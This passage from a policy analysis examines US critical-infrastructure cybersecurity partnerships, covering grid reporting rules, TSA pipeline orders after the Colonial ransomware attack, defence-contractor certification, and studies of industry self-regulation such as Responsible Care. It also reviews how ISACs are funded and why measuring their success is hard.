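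Utilities now have a legal duty to report some incidents to the E-ISAC and other bodies. The original duty covered very little. Utilities reported no cyber incidents under it in 2015 or 2016, although a federal response team handled 59 incidents in the wider energy sector in 2016. In 2018 FERC ordered NERC to extend the duty to attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

That change made it unclear which incidents utilities had to report, according to all 22 interviewees. One pointed out that a utility may face hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, so it could send in a great many useless reports or none at all. Utilities have only an hour to report a confirmed break-in, and many don't have security staff on duty overnight. So even with a duty to report, officials still have to trust companies to interpret it sensibly.

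### What compliance costs

All 22 people Sahin and colleagues interviewed accepted the security standards as a baseline, and none wanted to abolish them. Seventeen thought fines were necessary. One interviewee said that a $10 million fine on the utility Duke had got the whole industry's attention. Some interviewees were auditors or consultants whose jobs depend on the standards, but most had experience implementing them at utilities.

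They had many complaints about how the standards worked:

- **Paperwork.** One company spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit. Ten interviewees thought that the effort of preparing for audits was out of proportion to the security it brought.
- **Tiny violations.** Fourteen said that the rules allowed no deviation at all, so a utility that installs 99.9 percent of its software fixes on time has still broken them.
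- **Old rules.** A new standard can take two to four years. One interviewee said that the password rules still ruled out long, simple passphrases, which many security experts now prefer.

Large utilities wanted NERC to set a goal and let them work out how to reach it, while small ones often wanted exact instructions because they had nobody who could design a solution. A sector with very unequal members may struggle to find one rule that suits them all.

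Four interviewees also said that some auditors cared more about catching mistakes than improving security. One warned that punishing small errors "only causes people to want to hide what they are doing". These complaints support the fear that enforcement discourages openness, but they are as much about how auditors behave as about penalties. INPO's inspectors can be just as severe with nuclear plants, but the inspectors who work at other plants can also suggest fixes.

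### Pipelines after Colonial

Pipeline security stayed voluntary for much longer than electric grid security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued voluntary guidelines and offered to review companies' defences, but it had few people to do the reviews. GAO found in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security staff had fallen as low as one person in 2014.

Criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers and demanded a ransom, and on 7 May 2021 the company shut down a network that carried almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The shutdown lasted several days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial paid them about $4.4 million.

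TSA had offered Colonial a voluntary security review before the attack, but the company had postponed it. Colonial may have had ordinary reasons for the delay, including the pandemic, and the review might not have found the account the attackers used. Still, a voluntary programme can do little about a company that keeps postponing. In *Reframing the Debate on Cybersecurity Regulations*, Kayyem and Zabierek were also struck by how poorly prepared Colonial was for a successful attack. They argued that no system the public depends on so heavily should have an on/off switch as its only response plan.

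TSA issued its first mandatory order within three weeks. Operators of the most important pipelines had to name a security coordinator, report incidents to the government within 12 hours and compare their defences with TSA's existing guidelines. In July 2021 a second order required specific protections against ransomware and other attacks, a recovery plan and a review of how their computer systems fitted together.

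The industry objected that the second order was too detailed and that some of its requirements suited office computers better than pipeline controls. In July 2022, TSA rewrote the order to require certain results, such as keeping the pipeline running safely if hackers took over the office network, and let operators propose their own methods for TSA to approve. TSA also extended the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours.

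Years of voluntary cooperation may have made this correction easier, since TSA and the companies already knew each other. But TSA used its authority only after a crisis. Before 2021 companies had little reason to expect that it would, so its power to regulate did little to support the voluntary partnership.

The change has brought clear duties, named contacts, reports to government and plans that TSA can inspect. It is less clear whether pipelines have become safer, because nobody appears to have published figures comparing the number or severity of incidents before and after 2021. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general also told TSA to track better whether operators had carried out the orders. The orders expire after a year unless TSA renews them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

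### Defence contractors: from promises to certificates

Defence contractors' security duties were legally binding from the start. Contractors that handled sensitive military information had until the end of 2017 to adopt a list of 110 requirements. But for years the government largely relied on each company's assessment of itself, and no outsider had to check the answers before the company won a contract.

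The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently following the security measures they had agreed to. Some had basic failures, such as weak passwords and a lack of multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. In late 2020 the Pentagon began requiring contractors to file a security score, from −203 to a best of 110, in a government database, but most companies still calculated their own scores.

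One case shows how unreliable self-reported scores could be. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired found that the true score was −142. The company didn't correct the figure in the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the government $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had made false claims.

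Self-declared scores are a particular problem in an industry where companies bid against each other. A contractor that spends money to meet all 110 requirements has higher costs than a rival that only claims to meet them. Without checks, the rule gave an advantage to companies that exaggerated, even though it appeared to set a minimum standard for all bidders.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which a company can't win a contract unless it has the required status. For the least sensitive work, companies still only have to assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Many companies with more sensitive information must have an approved outside assessor check all 110 requirements, and the government itself assesses those with the most sensitive programmes.

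The Pentagon published a first version of the requirements in January 2020, simplified them in 2021 after complaints about cost and complexity, and began putting them into contracts on 10 November 2025. For the first year, the Pentagon relied mainly on self-assessments. Under the rule, outside certification becomes a normal condition for many contracts in the next phase, which starts on 10 November 2026. Full coverage is due two years later.

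The change had achieved little measurable by late 2026. The Pentagon expected that nearly 80,000 companies would eventually need an outside certificate, and only a few hundred had one by autumn 2025. The programme has probably made some contractors reexamine scores they had already filed, since a false score can now lose them a contract and expose them to a lawsuit. There is no good public evidence yet on whether foreign spies steal less from certified companies. Some small suppliers may decide that military work is not worth the expense.

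Pipeline operators and defence contractors needed different remedies. Many pipeline operators had no binding security duty, so TSA created one. Defence contractors had a formal duty, but no one verified that they had carried it out.

### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

Environmental regulation has better statistics on self-policing than cybersecurity, because government inspectors have recorded industrial violations for decades. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency began offering lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly and fixed them. A company could commit to doing this sincerely or mainly to look cooperative.

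Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested what separates the two. They used records from 1993 to 2003 for a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They looked at whether facilities that committed to regulating themselves later improved their compliance practices and results, and how this varied with the regulator's behaviour.

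Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

These findings can both be true because regular inspection and direct threats put different kinds of pressure on companies. An inspector who visits every company regularly makes it hard to pretend to comply, and reassures a careful company that its competitors can't cheat either. A company that signs up because an official singled it out and threatened penalties may feel that it has already done what the official wanted.

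The threat of regulation may get companies to join a partnership, but joining is only the second rung of the ladder of success measures. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that when a sector has agreed to security measures to avoid regulation, as water did, an observer should wait to see what companies do after the threat has passed.

Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes a related study in which Toffel and Short examined abnormal events that released toxic pollution. On average, these events declined at facilities that committed to police themselves, and regulators inspected those facilities less. But the researchers found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean records.

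So self-policing seems to have worked best for the companies that needed it least. It can still be useful, because inspectors can spend less time on reliable companies and more on the rest. But it is a poor way to reform the worst performers, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

Two things make these results harder to apply to security partnerships. Companies chose whether to commit, so those that improved may have been planning to improve anyway. Security is also harder to inspect than air pollution, because an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney but often has to judge defences that nobody has yet attacked. Companies can therefore make empty promises about security more easily, and surveillance is less effective at detecting them.

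### The case against mandates

People who run critical infrastructure often doubt that compliance makes them secure. In 2015 and 2016 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held workshops with experts from electricity, finance, communications, and oil and gas, including participants from ten energy companies, four large banks and two major communications providers. Brenner (2017) reported in *Keeping America Safe* that participants from every sector overwhelmingly saw a disconnect between mandatory compliance and better cybersecurity. Many from electricity and telecommunications thought that regulation either impeded investment in security or did nothing to encourage it.

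Their agreement is striking because the four sectors have very different rules. Regulated companies could be expected to dislike regulation, and most participants outside finance wanted the government to consider tax and regulatory incentives instead. But they also said that companies would not pool sensitive data or speak openly about test results unless they were sure the information would stay confidential and not be used for other purposes. Even good regulation can damage a partnership if it breaks that assurance.

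Opponents of mandates also argue that rules change too slowly. An attacker can switch methods in a day, while a utility may have to follow a standard proposed four years earlier. The time its security staff spend proving that they met an outdated requirement also leaves them less time to look for intruders. The Heritage Foundation's *Plotting a More Confident Course* used the electricity standards as an example and claimed that most experts thought the approach was falling short.

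Other critics of the electricity standards want to repair them. Alrich, in *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, identified four major problems with the standards and NERC's enforcement of them, but still considered the standards a powerful force for improving the grid's security. Most of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed took a similar view. The objection to slow, overly literal rules is therefore much stronger than the objection to having any rules at all.

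Brenner was less supportive of voluntary action than the workshops might suggest. He complained that most security standards were only advisory and that infrastructure operators had tended to focus on short-term fixes. He called for a "more directive approach" from government and industry leaders. Kayyem and Zabierek likewise argued that, without mandates, the market had not forced companies to adopt adequate security. They suggested letting each sector's lead agency write its own rules with advice from industry, to avoid imposing the same checklist on everyone.

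In *Integration of Effort*, Atkins and Lawson (2022) accepted part of the case on each side. They argued that government has to act because its interests only partly align with those of infrastructure owners. Goodwill alone doesn't close this gap between private and public losses, which also appeared in the Michigan fire.

But they also thought that standard regulation was unlikely to produce security by itself. Conditions change quickly, and neither the government nor the company has all the information and tools it needs. The government may know who the attacker is, while the company knows which computers the attacker could use to stop a turbine, and a fixed rule can't combine that knowledge during an attack.

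They recommended "integration of effort", in which the government plans and operates closely with the firms whose failure would do the most damage. CRISP is a reasonable example, since utilities supply network data and the government supplies intelligence. This is practical with a limited number of large, capable firms, but it offers much less to a small utility that needs someone to tell it which setting to change.

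## What does an established trade association add?

A small utility may be able to get that advice from its trade association, which companies in the industry pay to look after their shared interests. Associations mostly lobby, train people and hold conferences. But many were already well established when the government began asking sectors to organise their security, which should have given those sectors a head start.

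### What an association can supply

An association's simplest contribution is a way to reach companies quickly. The American Chemistry Council, which represents the leading US chemical companies, has run a 24-hour emergency center called CHEMTREC since 1971 to advise people dealing with chemical accidents. When the industry set up an ISAC in April 2002, the association ran it through CHEMTREC and paid the whole cost.

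An association can also speak for its industry. Railways, electricity companies and large water utilities had associations that the government recognised as their sectors' coordinators, and each also ran or managed an ISAC. Healthcare had no spokesman that everyone accepted.

Competitors who worry about antitrust law may feel safer at an association's meeting, where a lawyer can set the agenda and stop the discussion if it turns to prices. An association can also, at least in theory, expel a company that breaks its rules.

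### Who paid for the ISACs

In April 2004, GAO described how the 15 existing ISACs were organised and funded. It relied on interviews with ISAC officials and did not check the figures. The table groups the ISACs by their main source of funding.

| Main source of money | ISACs | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Finance, IT, water, railways | Annual fees, from nothing to $50,000 in finance and from $750 to $7,500 in water |
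| Trade associations | Electricity, chemicals, trucking, real estate | Associations paid from their own budgets |
| Federal government | Telecommunications, oil and gas, public transit, emergency services | Grants, or government staff and premises |
| State government or a university | State governments, research networks | New York State and Indiana University supported them |
| Nobody | Food | Staff of more than 40 trade associations volunteered |

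Some of the ISACs that charged fees also needed public money. The water ISAC had at most 300 member utilities. If all of them had paid the top fee, they would have raised $2.25 million, slightly more than the $2 million the Environmental Protection Agency gave the ISAC that year. Ten of the 15 ISACs told GAO that government funding was important to them.

Associations were most useful for reaching small companies. In March 2003 the finance ISAC's members held a large share of the sector's assets but made up only 0.2 percent of its firms. That December the ISAC introduced a free basic membership, and it sold associations a $10,000 licence to forward its most urgent alerts to their own members. By the following spring about a third of the sector's 25,000 firms were getting alerts through associations. No ISAC could have recruited those roughly 8,000 firms one by one in that time. GAO did not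 find out how many of them acted on the alerts.

The table doesn't show that any one source of funding works best. Reviewers rated finance, electricity and communications among the strong sectors, but finance's ISAC relied mainly on fees, electricity's on an association and communications' on the government. Associations also supported the real estate and food ISACs, yet reviewers rated their sectors, commercial facilities and food, among the weakest.

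### The chemical industry's promise

The best evidence on whether an association can make its members behave better comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started in 1989. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies suffered when others had accidents.

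Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, without specifying the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't set an amount.

Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

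### Why weak performers might join

A programme like this can attract careless companies, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose outsiders can see which companies belong but not how carefully they run their plants. If eight in ten members are careful, people will tend to assume that any given member is careful. A careless company can then gain a good reputation just by paying its dues. As more careless companies join, membership becomes weaker evidence of care, and careful companies gain less from belonging.

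King and Lenox tested for it with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members were larger and better known than other companies, as one would expect, since such companies have more reputation to lose. They were also dirtier than similar companies. That fits adverse selection, but dirty companies may also have joined because they had the most to learn. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

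Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary), and was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The whole industry was getting cleaner. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

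### Pollution and accidents

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that no database records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. If the company then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions there. This helps separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the type of company that joins, provided cleaning up one plant doesn't make it easier to clean up another.

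The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase cancelled nearly four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect in most of its calculations and increases of 7 to 9 percent in a few. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

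The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but they also tended to run more hazardous plants. After correcting for this and for companies' choice to join, the economists estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, and that it prevented about 69 percent of them.

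Responsible Care may well have made plants safer, but probably by much less than 69 percent. That estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers use. It also assumes that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members did. The same method implied that members would have had 6.70 accidents of the kinds most relevant to the codes but only 4.31 accidents of every kind, even though the second figure should include the first. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

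Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to companies having more to gain from preventing accidents. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs, and companies can often prevent accidents by getting managers to pay attention. Responsible Care was well suited to that because chief executives had to sign the reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually meant buying new equipment, and the law didn't yet restrict some of the chemicals, so a company could spend a lot and get little back.

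If the same applies to security, associations should find it easier to get members to prevent attacks that would stop their own work, such as ransomware in a factory, than attacks that mainly hurt others, such as spying on a phone company's customers. But none of these studies measured security. The association told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had introduced a separate, mandatory security programme with outside verification.

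### What outside certification changed

King has long argued that self-regulation needs outsiders. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

The chemical association moved some way towards this. It announced in 2002 that members would need certificates from independent auditors, launched the system in 2005 and required every member to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

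*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the change, and found that the certificates had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small improvement.

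A 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes two features of the system that may explain this. First, the auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting goals and reviewing progress, not whether it had reduced its pollution, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was good. Second, government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, which left less for a voluntary programme to add.

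Outside inspection can still work when the inspectors judge results and a bad grade has consequences, as peer review in nuclear power suggests.

### The food industry tries twice

The food industry already had many trade associations when it founded an ISAC in February 2002, earlier than most sectors. The Food Marketing Institute, which represents supermarkets and their suppliers, hosted it. But when GAO reviewed the center two years later, it had no funding and dealt only with physical threats, not cyberattacks. It could not analyse the information it received because members were worried about privacy, and it depended on DHS for analysis.

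The Food Marketing Institute suspended the center in 2008. Clay Detlefsen, a lawyer for the International Dairy Foods Association, said in ASIS International's *Food Sector Abandons Its ISAC* (2008) that this was because nobody was sending the center any information. The center had been waiting for warnings about terrorists but received none. Detlefsen added that the industry's many associations already existed mainly to share information with their members, and that people would have plenty of other ways to spread the word about a real threat.

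Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that the first center had instead failed because members were reluctant to share information with competitors and feared antitrust trouble. Both explanations may be partly right, since GAO had recorded members' worries about privacy in 2004. But Detlefsen's account is better evidence of why the center closed, because he was involved and spoke about it within months. Members' reluctance and fears would also have mattered less if they had had something urgent to tell each other.

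Food companies started again in 2013, this time without an association as host. They formed a special interest group inside the IT sector's ISAC, which already had analysts and tools for dealing with cyberattacks. The threat had become much more obvious by 2021, when a ransomware attack shut the US beef plants of JBS, the world's largest meat company. On 24 May 2023, IT-ISAC (2023) announced that the group had become a separate food and agriculture ISAC, citing increasing threats.

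The new center still shares resources with its parent, and companies pay one fee to belong to both. In a 2024 presentation, the Food and Ag-ISAC said members had wanted their own ISAC but didn't want to lose what they had built inside the parent. It counted 167 ransomware attacks on the sector in 2023. It issues warnings every day, unlike the first center, which had almost nothing to report.

Associations now have a smaller role that suits them better. They pass the center's warnings on to companies that don't belong to it. One of these associations is FMI, formerly the Food Marketing Institute, which had closed the first center.

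The return is hard to attribute to any single cause, because by then companies faced a steady stream of attacks, Congress had given them legal protection in 2015, and they had spent ten years getting to know each other. But the industry had strong associations in 2002, 2008 and 2023, so the associations can't explain why the first attempt failed and the second survived.

It is also too soon to call the second attempt a success for the whole sector. The claim that members share actively comes from the center's own director, Scott Algeier. The center says it has members of all sizes, but the ones it names are large companies such as PepsiCo, Tyson and Cargill, in a sector that also includes about 2 million farms.

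### Lobbyist and watchdog

Lobbying and security work give an association conflicting goals. A lobbyist who wants to prevent new rules needs to show that the industry is already safe, but security work depends on companies admitting where they are vulnerable. A member may hesitate to report a serious weakness to an organisation that is telling Congress there is no problem.

The chemical association had this conflict from the start. A handful of sulphuric acid makers founded it in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. King and Lenox argued that Responsible Care, too, was protecting the industry's reputation more than the air or water, and an association can repair a reputation without changing what its members do. The political scientist Michael Givel read association documents that had once been confidential and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to fend off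 regulation.

The conflict is worse because an association that expels a large member loses that member's dues and some of its claim to speak for the industry. Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes, noted that companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. A company that dislikes a strict code can therefore leave without losing much. According to Nash, associations have imposed strict codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

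Lobbying can also help security. Business groups have pressed Congress to renew the legal protections in the 2015 information-sharing law. That law helped encourage food companies to try an ISAC again, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But associations can use the same skills to block measures that would make a sector safer. Two national water associations joined the lawsuit that in 2023 stopped federal officials from adding cybersecurity to inspections of water systems.

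An industry can reduce the conflict by putting the two jobs in separate organisations. In the nuclear industry, the Nuclear Energy Institute lobbies and INPO inspects plants. The food ISAC has its own board and income, though it also contacts members of Congress. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in 2023, faces the same choice.

### Which advantages take time

Some of what an association offers takes time to build. Members have to learn whom to call and whom to trust, and officials have to accept that the association speaks for the industry. The food companies needed ten years of working together before they set up their own center. A new body can rely on existing associations for some of this, as the finance ISAC did when it sold them licences to forward its alerts, but those associations must already have built their contact lists.

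Expertise depends more on money. Six of the 15 ISACs in GAO's study hired contractors to run their daily operations. The water ISAC's managers chose their contractor because its staff already had security clearances and could run a secure communications system. The first food ISAC had no funding, so it relied on volunteers from its member associations.

How well an association enforces its rules depends little on its age. The chemical association was 117 years old when it launched Responsible Care, yet it let members grade themselves. INPO was new when it began inspecting nuclear plants, and the Cyber Threat Alliance was young when it introduced its contribution rule. Unlike Responsible Care, both had rules under which a member could lose something it needed.

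## Do these traits cause success, or do they only accompany it?

The nuclear industry and the Cyber Threat Alliance got their members to contribute by writing rules with real consequences, and many other sectors could try the same approach. So traits such as regulation or a shared threat may matter less than reviewers think. They may be common in sectors that run their partnerships well for other reasons.

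### Too few sectors to compare

Banks have strict regulators, plenty of money and long-established trade associations, and they face constant attacks. The finance partnership might succeed because of any one of these traits, or only because banks have all four.

To separate the effects of these traits, a researcher needs sectors that have one trait without the others. Four yes-or-no traits can combine in 16 ways, and the United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so even a perfectly even spread would give only one example of each combination. In practice the traits cluster, because governments tend to regulate dangerous industries, and those industries also have more reason to organise.

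With so few cases, luck can also produce a convincing pattern. Of the twelve sectors that reviewers described most fully, six come out as strong, four as weak and two as mixed. If a trait has no effect but happens to be present in five of the ten sectors rated strong or weak, there is a 26 percent chance that at least four of those five will be strong, which would look like good evidence for the trait. Somebody who tests four unrelated traits of this kind has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one that looks that good.

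Nearly all the evidence also comes from the United States. Every US sector deals with the same federal government under the same information-sharing law, so comparing sectors can't show how much the government or the law matters. Carr (2016), in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, interviewed officials and companies in both Britain and the United States, but chose the two countries because their approaches were so similar.

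The reviewers are not fully independent of each other either, since Carr and Koski both relied on GAO for sector comparisons. If GAO misjudged a sector, the mistake could easily recur in later work.

### Causes that may be results

In September 2023 GAO reviewed how the government and infrastructure owners share information about cyber threats. It interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including two ISACs and four sector councils. Twenty of the 21 said strong relationships helped, more than named any other factor.

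Strong relationships between members are hard to interpret as a cause of success, because a partnership that works also produces them. People who have handled incidents together trust each other more when the next one happens. CSIS noted that a partnership can partly shape its members' incentives by giving them something valuable early. It also observed that the same partnership goes through weak and strong periods, which fixed traits of a sector can't explain.

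GAO's 2006 interviews were slightly better evidence, because participants credited relationships that predated the new councils. But some of those relationships came from earlier partnerships, such as the electricity companies' joint reliability body.

A similar problem can bias comparisons against regulation. Binding rules for electricity and pipelines came only after serious failures, so a researcher who compared sectors just after one might conclude that regulation goes with poor security.

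### Why nobody simply measures security

A direct measure of security would settle many of these arguments. Three candidates are how quickly firms fix known software flaws, how long they take to detect intruders, and the scores that commercial rating companies give them. Atkins and Lawson rejected all three and relied on interviews and public documents.

Each of these measures can mislead:

- **Fixing flaws.** In 2020 researchers were recording nearly 50 new software vulnerabilities a day, and most of them don't matter to any given company. A firm that fixes the five dangerous ones is safer than a firm that fixes 90 percent of the rest.
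- **Time to detection.** This counts only the intruders that somebody finds. If better monitoring uncovers a spy who has been in the network for three years, the firm's average gets worse on the day its security improves.
- **Outside ratings.** These depend heavily on what a rating company can see from the internet, which may reveal little about the controls inside a water plant.

Interviews avoid these problems but depend on people's judgement. Atkins and Lawson started with a low opinion of the electricity sector and later revised it, which means that a sector's ranking can change even when the sector hasn't.

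Participants who respond may not be typical either. When the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security asked 135 participants in one sharing programme for their views, only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and those the inspectors interviewed found the programme useful.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as success. According to MIT Political Science's *Defining Success and Mapping the Road Ahead for Public-Private Partnership* (2021), the government has never clearly said what its partnership policy should achieve. In a 2023 review, GAO recommended that the White House cyber office choose ways to measure the results of its information-sharing projects. The office disagreed with the recommendation, but by December 2024 its officials were describing plans to add some measures. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the government was using the right mix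 of sharing methods. By September 2025 CISA had sent documents, including agendas and meeting notes, but GAO did not accept them as an assessment.

### Partners who want different things

Carr made the more basic objection that governments and companies mean different things by security. Governments treat it as a public good, like defence, while companies treat it as a matter of money and reputation. Companies will pay to prevent a failure only as long as prevention costs less than the failure would cost them.

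Companies also tend to accept ordinary hackers as their own problem, but not attacks on the country. One witness told Congress that industry expected the government to deal with organised crime, terrorists and hostile states. Under government strategies, meanwhile, companies were expected to take the lead in protecting their own networks. Carr concluded that the partners had a "disputed responsibility" rather than a shared one.

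GAO's 2023 interviews fit this description. Nine of the 14 federal agencies complained that companies did not volunteer enough information, but none of the seven other bodies did. Four of those seven complained that the information they got from government was too vague or general to act on, although five of the federal agencies admitted this too.

If Carr is right, the verdict on a sector's partnership depends on whom the reviewer asks. Companies might be happy with a partnership that sends them useful warnings and keeps new rules away, even if it leaves the country exposed to a foreign army's hackers. The IT sector may be an example. CSIS called its partnership a lasting success in 2013, but a 2010 GAO study that Carr cites found that the sector showed little or no commitment to carrying out agreed plans and recommendations. Of ten things the government expected from the sector, it delivered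 well only on technical expertise.

The objection has limits. Carr based it mainly on official documents, and the interviews that supplemented them were informal and anonymous. The objection also applies to every sector, so it can't by itself explain why some do better. But the gap between private and public interests is wider in some sectors, such as telecommunications, than in others, such as nuclear power. Carr's argument is therefore a reason to consider who suffers from an attack, as well as how many firms it threatens.

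### What the participation figures show

The government does have figures for one programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA has run since 2016. It lets companies and agencies automatically exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. It is free, so cost should not keep many firms out. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column includes suggested defences as well as signs of attack.

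| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of items is a poor measure of how willing firms are to share. It collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing, over unspecified security concerns, The Record reported. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the items available to all participants. In 2020, when the number was near its peak, the programme had made limited progress in improving the quality of its information (DHS OIG 2022).

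The fall in participants is more informative. Their number halved between 2020 and 2021, even though companies had legal protection for sharing throughout this period and ransomware attacks hit Colonial and the meat company JBS in 2021. Neither legal protection nor a growing threat was enough to keep organisations in this programme. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants.

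But organisations that left may have kept sharing elsewhere. The finance sector's ISAC reported its large rise in sharing just as participation in the government programme was collapsing. The Treasury, the lead agency for finance, did not use the programme to receive warnings in 2023 or 2024, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Its staff instead prepared unclassified versions of intelligence about threats to banks and sent them to the sector. The finance partnership, the most admired in the country, might therefore look weak if judged by this programme alone.

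Membership figures can support opposite conclusions about whether a partnership has succeeded. In June 2022, only 68 of the more than 3,000 eligible organisations, about 2 percent, took part in CRISP, the network-monitoring programme for energy companies. But the electricity ISAC later estimated that CRISP's participants serve more than 90 percent of US electricity customers. The programme therefore looks like a success if the goal is to prevent a national blackout, but a failure if it is to protect small utilities.

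None of these figures measure whether warnings prevent harm, and nobody appears to have published a good study of that question. Comparing ISAC members with other firms would not be enough, because members tend to be larger and have more security staff. A better study would compare similar firms that received the same warning early or late, counting how many in each group fixed the flaw and how many suffered a break-in. Agencies already delay warnings by accident. For example, the FBI told election officials in March 2022 about attacks that took place in October 2021.

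### Is it really the lead agency?

Perhaps strong sectors just have better officials, since Atkins and Lawson found that a lead agency's history, expertise and resources matter.

Evidence from the energy sector supports this explanation. The Department of Energy was one of only four agencies in GAO's review that used more than half of the 11 sharing methods GAO identified, and it helps pay for CRISP. By contrast, the Department of Agriculture told GAO that many food businesses might have no direct relationship with the department.

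Other sectors fit less well. Reviewers rate finance highly, although the Treasury used fewer than half of the methods and GAO had found in 2020 that the department was not tracking its sector's security projects. The Department of Health and Human Services had a formal agreement with the healthcare ISAC, and the Environmental Protection Agency had none with the water ISAC, yet in 2007 reviewers viewed water more favorably than healthcare.

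The best test is to compare sectors that share a lead agency. The Department of Homeland Security leads the nuclear power and chemical sectors, which reviewers rated as strong, but also commercial facilities, which they rated among the weakest. Offices within the department may have differed in skill, and nuclear plants also had their own regulator. Still, the department could not get stadiums, casinos and office blocks to organise as nuclear companies had, even though it paid contractors to help.

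An agency's skill may also come partly from the sector it works with. Officials who deal with a few large power companies can get to know them all, but even capable officials at the Department of Agriculture would struggle to do the same with 2 million farms. The lead agency probably affects how well a partnership works, but it is unlikely to account for most of the difference between sectors.

### Faults that every sector shares

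Some problems have little to do with the sector. In GAO's 2023 review, 13 of the 21 organisations questioned said that limits on sharing classified or sensitive information were an obstacle, and 10 said that warnings came too late. All 14 federal agencies among them acknowledged that at least one of the six main problems remained in their sectors. GAO asked open questions and counted the answers, so an organisation that did not mention a problem may still have had it. The criticism of the government's conduct is more believable because most of the organisations were themselves federal agencies.

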